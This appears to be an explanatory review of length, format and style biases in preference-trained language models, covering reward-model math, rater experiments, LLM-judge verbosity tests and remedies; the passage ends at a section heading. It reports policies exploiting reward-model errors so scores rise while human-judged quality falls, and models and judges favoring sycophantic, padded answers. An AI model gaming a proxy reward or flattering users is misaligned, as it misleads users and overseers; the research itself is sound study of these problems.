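# Length, style and formatting biases in language models trained on preferences

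## How preference training works and where style enters

Language models trained on people's preferences tend to drift toward longer, more heavily formatted and more polished answers, whether or not the content improves. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that isn't justified by their extra content. Format bias is a similarly unjustified preference for lists, bold text, headers, links or emoji. Both are easiest to understand through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method in which researchers first noticed them and which became widely known through ChatGPT.

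Take an ordinary question: how long should an egg boil if the yolk is to stay runny? One possible answer has two sentences.

> Six minutes, counted from when the egg goes into boiling water. Then hold it under cold water so that it stops cooking.

Another runs longer.

> **Soft-boiled eggs, step by step**
>
> - **Boil the water first.** Starting from a full boil makes the timing predictable.
> - **Lower the egg in gently.** A spoon helps prevent cracks.
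> - **Cook for six minutes.** This gives a set white and a runny yolk.
> - **Cool it at once.** Cold water stops the cooking.
> - **Serve right away.** Toast and a pinch of salt go well with it.
>
> Cooking times vary with egg size and altitude, and some people should avoid undercooked eggs.

Both answers give six minutes. The long one adds a couple of useful points, such as the remark about altitude, and several that nobody asked about. A rater with a hundred more pairs to judge before the end of a shift will probably pick the long one, because it looks like more work and nothing in it is wrong. She would have to read both closely to notice that the only number that matters is the same in each.

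*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains why a state such as haste does little harm in one rater but can do more when many raters share it: independent errors cancel as the data accumulate, while a shared shift can persist into the trained model. Nobody has yet measured how large that effect is in real systems. Not all raters are hurried, however. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and their raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Even so, the rating instructions gave additional helpful information higher priority than the amount of irrelevant information, so a careful rater could have chosen the long egg answer by following the rules.

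### From examples to a score

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a large model at this stage, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model generated George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar of 2009.

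Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained language model to answer questions. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The resulting SFT model gives usable answers, but it has only learned to imitate examples, which don't show which of two acceptable answers is better.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one the rater preferred. The label records very little of the rater's reasoning. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to mark how well the sources supported each claim and how much they trusted those sources, but trained only on the final verdict, merging "much better" with "better". They also tried using the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

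Next, developers train a reward model on the pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(y)$. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap affects these chances, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves them the same.

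Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all pairs. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the pair contributes 0.31 to this loss; if it scores one point lower, 1.31. Any feature that helps to predict the label brings the loss down, whether it is accuracy, tone or the number of words. The formula has no term that separates good reasons from bad ones, and so style enters here.

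### Optimizing the score

In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the SFT model would seldom write.

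Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this scheme at OpenAI to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Their final models used $\beta = 0.05$. At that setting, the penalty for an answer that training has made twenty times more probable is only $0.05 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.15 reward points.

The penalty is there because the reward only approximates what people prefer. Raters supply a sample of judgments, the reward model fits that sample imperfectly, and Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that only maximizes the score may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light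 optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people liked.

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to use preferences. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Nakano and colleagues found that people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from their largest imitation-trained model 68% of the time, against 58% for the reinforcement-learning version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. An LLM judge is a language model that developers use to pick the better of two answers, either to label training pairs or to evaluate the finished model.

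### Why the cheap feature rises first

When training optimizes the score, a feature increases early if the model can easily produce it and it correlates even slightly with preference. This happens because of the KL penalty and what the SFT model already does.

Suppose that, on some prompt, the SFT model writes a long answer half the time and an excellent answer one time in fifty, and that length and excellence are independent. Suppose also that the reward model rightly gives more weight to excellence, adding 1 point for it and 0.5 for length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an excellent answer beats an otherwise equal one 73% of the time, and a long answer beats an otherwise equal short one 62% of the time.

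The ideal policy under the objective above multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In this example, that multiplies the odds of an excellent answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and the odds of a long one by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

| Penalty | Long answers | Excellent answers | Share of the reward gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
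| SFT model | 50% | 2% | – |
| $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 5% | 65% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 73% | 13% | 51% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 88% | 53% | 27% |

With a strong penalty, length supplies about two thirds of the improvement in score, although it carries half the weight. Making more answers long incurs less of the penalty than making more answers excellent. Increasing the share of long answers from 50% to 73% adds 0.11 units of KL divergence, while increasing the share of excellent answers by the same 23 percentage points, from 2% to 25%, adds 0.43.

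As the penalty weakens in this example, excellent answers become nearly as common as long ones, but only because the reward model scores excellence perfectly. If the reward model instead misses half of what makes an answer excellent and awards 0.5 points for it, then at $\beta = 0.25$ the policy writes long answers 88% of the time and excellent ones 13%. Practical training favors length even more, because the policy learns only from the answers it samples. At the start of training, a batch of 64 would contain about 32 long answers and one excellent one.

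*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same pattern for a model's habit of agreeing with the user, and the algebra applies to any feature. When the penalty is strong, the change in how often a feature appears is approximately its covariance with the reward among the starting model's answers, divided by $\beta$. For a yes-or-no feature that appears with probability $p$, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for length in the example and about 0.02 for excellence. If the starting model's answers never vary in a feature, training cannot change how often it appears, however much raters would like it. Best-of-$n$ sampling shifts features in the same direction, and a larger $n$ means stronger optimization.

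### Correlation, cause and growth

Three claims are easy to conflate but need different evidence: that raters choose longer answers, that length itself makes raters choose an answer, and that training on those choices makes models verbose.

A correlation between length and preference is a property of a set of labels. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three datasets, where chance would give 50%. The figure for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries was between 54% and 57%. Longer answers may have been preferred because they contained more of what the reader needed, and Singhal and colleagues grant that length can be legitimate to optimize for that reason.

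Length has a causal effect if raters prefer the same content when it is longer. To test for this effect, an experimenter would have to rewrite the two-sentence egg answer at twice the length without adding information, then show raters both versions. Counting preference labels can't establish the effect because length and content change together in ordinary data.

The growth in a policy's answer length from before training to after can be far out of proportion to the correlation between length and preference in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured a dialogue dataset from Anthropic in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. Models they trained on such data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average. Growth could also come from the training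 algorithm, with little contribution from the raters, and for some years many researchers seem to have assumed this.

### The first reports

Longer outputs appeared in early work on RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length, but their trained models still wrote longer summaries than the human ones. To control for this confounder, they fitted a regression that predicted the preferred summary from the identity of the two models and the log ratio of the lengths, then set that ratio to zero. The preference for their models over the human summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, and their largest model still won about 65% of the time.

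The reward model also favored longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it 63% to 66% of the time (the paper's text and appendix give slightly different figures).

Singhal and colleagues later wrote that earlier papers had noticed the increase in length but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO" (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm most of them used). This may be a fair description of the field's attitude, but it is less fair to Stiennon and colleagues, who measured the effect and corrected for it. Singhal and colleagues also list WebGPT among the earlier papers, but the WebGPT paper does not compare answer lengths before and after training.

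In a second OpenAI summarization project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers told raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. Under that instruction, length had no significant effect on the judgments.

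## What human raters prefer

Some researchers have deliberately varied the length of answers, or another feature of style, to test whether that feature itself sways raters. Many of the raters were paid crowd workers, who often favored longer and more confident answers and missed factual errors. Raters with more expertise, or with a way to check the answers, did better, though not reliably.

### Answers with planted flaws

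Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each one in twelve ways. Half of the answers had about 100 words and half about 50. At each length, one answer was correct and the other five each had a different flaw: one minor factual error, about three minor errors, about three major errors, spelling mistakes, or bad grammar. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors could be absurd, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

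The researchers hired 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the answers in pairs. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before each choice. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 pairs, spending about two minutes on each. The experts needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not have to be specialists in the subject. GPT-4 and Claude-1 served as LLM judges.

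Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like the Bradley–Terry scores in RLHF but use different units. Every type of answer starts at 1000, and a 400-point gap means the higher-rated type is preferred at odds of ten to one. Each cell below lists the 100-word version first and the 50-word version second.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
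| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

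Crowd raters gave long answers with major factual errors a higher Elo rating (1025) than short correct ones (970). At those ratings, the long, wrong answer has an expected win rate of about 58%, counting a tie as half a win. Experts rated the long, wrong answers at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029, which lowers the expected win rate of the wrong answer to about 31%.

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from the crowd by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. Among the experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and adding the errors lowered it by 270, so they also preferred longer answers but penalized errors far more.

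Wu and Aji's summary, that answers with factual errors scored higher than short or ungrammatical ones, therefore needs qualifying. Among the experts, it holds only for answers with a single minor error. The crowd rated answers with major errors above ungrammatical ones, but only by 10 points, which is too little to mean much. The summary fits the LLM judges better, since both rated answers with several minor errors above a short correct one, and answers with several major errors above ungrammatical ones.

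The human ratings are also rough. Crowd workers agreed with experts on individual pairs barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the experts saw some types of answer in only about 28 comparisons.

Raters may prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one because it covers more. A second round of ratings, in which the researchers asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, is therefore better evidence of a length bias. Cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its accuracy rating from 1056 to 963 with the crowd and from 1180 to 1040 with the experts, though neither version contained an error. The human raters judged all three qualities in one interface, so their general impression of an answer may have influenced its accuracy rating. GPT-4, which received a separate query for each quality, lowered the accuracy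 rating by only 42 points.

### Longer explanations and confidence

People also trust a longer explanation more when they see just one answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 paid participants answers from three language models to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), which was what the model wrote when not asked to be brief. Others came with a short explanation (24 to 34 words) or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Different participants saw the same question with different explanations.

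On questions most participants knew little about, each increase in the length of the explanation made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer more credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did. The long explanations added reasons as well as words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

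A smaller experiment with a newer model found a less regular pattern. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare $70 an hour to judge 15 explanations that GPT-5 had written for critical-thinking questions. The researchers had put an error into the conclusion of seven explanations but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader might catch it without outside knowledge. Participants caught the error an estimated 25% of the time in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

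These percentages are weak evidence. Friedman and colleagues sorted the explanations into thirds by length instead of rewriting each one at three lengths. With seven wrong explanations split among three groups, each group has only a few questions, so one hard question could produce much of the difference.

### Assertive and polished answers

A confident tone can also make raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong.

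| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The more errors a style actually contained, the fewer the crowd raters reported. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in them. The researchers concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

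Other crowd workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Answers that seemed more assertive tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), though raters may also have judged answers to be assertive because they were good in other ways. Longer answers also scored higher, but only up to the length at which they became repetitive.

A polished style can also make a weak model look like a strong one. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, and rated roughly 70% of the imitations as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning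 algorithm with the same overview, list and closing summary that ChatGPT used, but the content was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that style misled the raters. That's plausible, but they didn't vary style while holding content fixed. Imitation had also made the models much better at following instructions, and raters could reasonably reward that.

### Programmers who could test the answers

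Raters who can check answers often prefer the shorter, less polished one. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked twelve programmers, eleven of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programming. The researchers gave both answers the same formatting and let participants search documentation and run the code. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and, on average, rated the human answers more correct, concise and useful.

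In a wider sample of 517 questions, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human answers. The researchers found redundant, irrelevant or excess material in 77% of ChatGPT's answers.

Although the programmers could run the code, they failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The second figure is less striking given that five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study contained errors.

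In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), by contrast, developers preferred ChatGPT to Stack Overflow in 203 of 300 ratings. Their preferences correlated only weakly (0.26) with whether they thought ChatGPT's answer was correct. To learn whether testing the code explains the difference between the two comparisons, researchers would have to show the same answers to programmers with and without a way to run the code.

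### Why raters may favor length

One explanation is that readers who can't judge an answer's content treat its length as a sign of effort or coverage. Long answers often do cover more. Steyvers and colleagues infer that their participants read this way. They also cite a 2023 trial by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even though the information was the same. The trial doesn't show what readers took the length to mean. Kabir and colleagues asked their participants why they had believed wrong answers, and seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations. This fits the idea that length is a cue, although people can be wrong about why they believed something.

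Lack of time is another plausible cause. Hosking and colleagues paid raters 30 pence to score a pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on each pair. Raters who looked for errors earned twice as much per pair, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. This pace probably affected their judgments, but none of these experiments randomly varied how much time raters had.

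The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps raters catch errors. Wu and Aji's experts noticed major errors that the crowd let pass. Six of Kabir and colleagues' programmers blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors, but the study found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues also did not find that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both null results rely on participants' own reports of their knowledge, which may be inaccurate.

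Rating guidelines can favor longer answers without mentioning length. Wu and Aji attribute part of the preference for longer answers to one of their criteria, "the level of detail", and the WebGPT instructions also leaned toward detail. Guidelines can't be the whole explanation, because Hosking and colleagues told the raters judging overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important, and those raters still favored longer answers up to a point.

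Instructions do change raters' judgments, though. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list of errors. The length budget for OpenAI's book summaries is another example. Some guidelines now treat length as separate from quality. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, include a verbosity scale on which an answer can count as verbose because of either repetition or "rich and insightful detail".

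Finally, a rater seldom has to use the answer. She can approve of the long egg recipe without having to find the boiling time in it while she cooks. This may matter a good deal, but it's the least tested of the explanations. The closest evidence is an experiment on note-taking by Chen and colleagues, described by Friedman and colleagues. People preferred more help from an AI system because it saved effort, but they did better on a test after an intermediate amount. People can therefore prefer something that serves them less well, although the experiment varied the amount of help and not the length of an answer.

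### Ordinary users

Nearly all of these raters were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked. People who ask their own questions have to read and use the answers, so they may prefer shorter ones. Visitors to public leaderboards ask their own questions and also tend to vote for longer answers, but they compare two answers side by side, which people rarely do when they need to know something.

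*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for needless length, cites 2024 work by Juneja and colleagues in which users often preferred short answers to simple tasks. It also cites Chou and Hsu, who in 2021 linked lower mental effort in chatbot conversations with more positive attitudes and a stronger intention to keep using the system. This association doesn't establish that shorter answers would bring users back.

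Preferences also vary with the person and the occasion. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a review of research on how people want assistants to communicate, describes a 2019 experiment with a music recommender that could show a chart explaining each song. People who don't much enjoy effortful thinking felt more confident in their playlists when they could open the chart, while those who do enjoy it felt less confident.

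The same review describes a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that directly varied the length of recommendations in imagined restaurant visits. A wordy recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when dining with friends, but not when dining alone. In a second study, the extra words helped only when people knew little about their companion.

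## How reward models and automated judges enlarge the preference

A reward model can turn raters' slight preference for long answers into a consistent one, even when it learns that preference accurately. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that captures this exactly gives the longer answer an extra 0.2 points, so the longer answer always scores higher when the two are otherwise equal. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer will then always keep the longer one, although raters chose the shorter one 45% of the time.

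Answers usually differ in many ways, so 0.2 points would decide only the close cases. But reward models can also give a feature too much weight or favor one that people dislike. To find such errors, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in one feature, and people's verdicts on those pairs.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues built pairs of this kind, called counterfactual pairs, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). The pairs covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Each feature had 100 questions, and GPT-4o wrote the answers.

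To isolate the effect of length, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. GPT-4o first made the answer longer, with instructions to change nothing else, and then shortened that longer version under the same restriction. The researchers compared the two rewrites because both would contain GPT-4o's incidental changes. If they had compared the longer version with the original, a preference for it could have come from changes in wording and tone.

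The rewrites still don't perfectly isolate the feature being tested. In the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a mention of jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so the longer version also has more information and more technical language.

Four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork, scored the pairs, and three LLM judges compared them. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human verdict. Most of these people were crowd workers, who had to justify each choice in writing. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those needed specialist knowledge.

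Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the altered answer in pair $i$ minus the score of the other answer, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority chose the altered answer and 0 if it didn't. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the altered answer, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can match people on skew and still have high miscalibration. For example, if people and a model each chose the longer answer in half the pairs, but in opposite halves, they would have the same skew and disagree on every pair.

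The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. Averaged over the five features, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

Skew was highest for structure, at 89.5%, but this does not count as an error by the same standard because people chose the structured versions about as often. Miscalibration was only about 13% to 15%.

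Wu and Aji's raters favored longer answers, but GPT-4 had written those answers from scratch, so they could include more information. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters rejected padded answers, which suggests that people like what long answers usually contain more than length itself. However, the studies also used different questions and raters.

Individual verdicts on length were unreliable. The reported agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one in six of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, no more than chance would produce. Three other raters might have reversed many of those verdicts, so part of the measured miscalibration on length is probably noise. The overall lean toward shorter answers is more reliable because it pools all the pairs.

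### What the training labels contained

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find out where the reward models had learned these preferences. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was labeled as the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labeled as preferred 54.4% of the time.

The preference for structured answers rose from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models, but this is not clear evidence of amplification. People preferred structure just as strongly in controlled pairs, where the answers had no other differences. In ordinary training pairs, one answer may have a list while the other has the right facts, which makes the preference for lists look weaker. Jargon is a better example of amplification, since the labels favored it only slightly and people mostly rejected it in the controlled pairs.

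The reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to explain by an imbalance in the sampled training labels. Length had about the same correlation with those labels as with human verdicts on the controlled pairs, where people leaned toward the shorter answer.

Across all five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human verdicts and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. On average, the features counted slightly against an answer with people and moderately in its favor with the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for models as for people, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs.

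### Training on counterexamples

As a remedy, the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs in which only the rejected answer has the feature. To make these pairs, they took Skywork pairs where neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. For length, they used 1,000 examples.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

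The models improved mostly on jargon and vagueness. On length, they chose the longer answer about 15 points less often, but their miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It is therefore unclear whether they got better at picking the answers people preferred. Noise in the human verdicts may have hidden some progress.

Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not favored more than people did, but neither rise was statistically significant. Corrections can also overshoot in ordinary use. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models penalize verbose answers.

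With 100 questions and three judgments per pair, the study can detect a large gap between models and people but not small changes after a remedy. It covers only single questions in English. It also tests only four reward models, all trained on one data collection, so its results can't establish how common these biases are elsewhere.

### LLM judges

The three LLM judges in the same study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a judge to label training pairs passes its preferences on to the model trained on those pairs.

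Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether automated judges prefer longer answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

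Plain repetition is easy to spot, however, and GPT-4 did favor longer answers in Wu and Aji's experiment.

A more recent test used padding that is harder to notice. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers to 50 questions and then expand them without adding facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Verbosity bias is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so it runs from −1 to +1. If a judge calls no ties, a bias of +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

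Soumik also changed the instructions. One version asked for a verdict with brief reasoning, another required a step-by-step analysis first, and a third added a scoring rubric and presented each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis, rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
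| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Some judges favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones, and a judge's preference can change with the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter answers with the basic prompt but toward longer ones with either of the more elaborate prompts. Asking a judge to reason more carefully therefore didn't generally reduce the length bias. The same judges mostly favored markdown more strongly than length.

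A bias of −0.12 means that Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was also shorter than the answer it was supposed to expand. Soumik scored verdicts by actual length, so the answer counted as longer in those pairs was the original, not the padded one. An earlier analysis missed this, and the paper still includes its conclusion that all five judges favored shorter answers, which the corrected figures contradict.

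As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the full version was more complete. With the basic prompt, the judges chose the full version 88% to 100% of the time. So all five could recognize useful length, but they differed in how they treated padding.

One large audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), appears to find almost no verbosity bias. It tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The 21 judges include all five that Soumik tested. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest bias in his test, had a correlation of 0.001 in the audit.

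Different methods could explain part of this conflict. MT-Bench pairs come from different models and vary in quality, so a preference that decides near-ties may have little effect on the total. But *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analyzing evaluations, reports that answer length on MT-Bench correlates strongly with win rate for both GPT-4 and human annotators. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties, so their verdicts should show some of that correlation even if length itself didn't influence them.

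The values are also suspiciously uniform. Chance alone would typically move a correlation over 2,391 comparisons by about 0.02, so even judges indifferent to length would tend to have correlations further from zero than these. A calculation error is a real possibility. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to one way of asking judges for verdicts, and it is weak evidence that newer judges have lost the bias.

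*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis that split win rates into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't, and attributed the advantage of longer answers mainly to the additional information they contain. That may well be true of ordinary answers, but it can't explain why some judges prefer an expanded answer that adds no facts.

### Length as a shortcut

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a causal account of length bias in reward models. Raters may prefer long answers for qualities that can come with length, such as thoroughness, and also for the length itself, but their labels don't separate these causes.

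A reward model can also learn to detect length much more easily than helpfulness. A model that relies on length can do well on held-out test pairs, because length predicts the labels there too. The shortcut fails once the policy writes long answers that aren't thorough.

Shen and colleagues found correlations between length and reward of 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39 in three reward models, and Singhal and colleagues measured similar relationships. Such correlations would also arise if longer answers were simply better. In a more informative experiment, Shen and colleagues built a crude reward model intended to learn only simple patterns such as length. It was much smaller than the main model and had a higher learning rate, and random noise in its input obscured the meaning of the text.

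They then used each reward model to train Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA. Answers grew 34% longer with the ordinary reward model and 33% longer with the crude one. Apparent quality, measured by the average score from a separate reward model, rose from 0.19 to 0.24 with the ordinary model but fell to 0.15 with the crude one.

The remedy, called a product of experts, multiplies the outputs of the main and crude reward models during training to predict the preferred answer. The crude model can account for the effect of length on preferences, which puts less pressure on the main model to learn it. Developers then discard the crude model and train the policy with the main one.

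With this method, Alpaca's answers grew by 14% instead of 34%. Human evaluators preferred these answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win, though Shen and colleagues used only a limited number of samples. The three correlations fell only to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30, so some bias remained.

The size of the correlation was also a poor guide to how much longer a model's answers would become. BLOOMZ's reward model had the highest correlation, but its answers were only 2% longer after training. Alpaca's had the lowest, and its answers lengthened the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a stronger correlation does not always produce a larger increase in length.

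### What optimization adds

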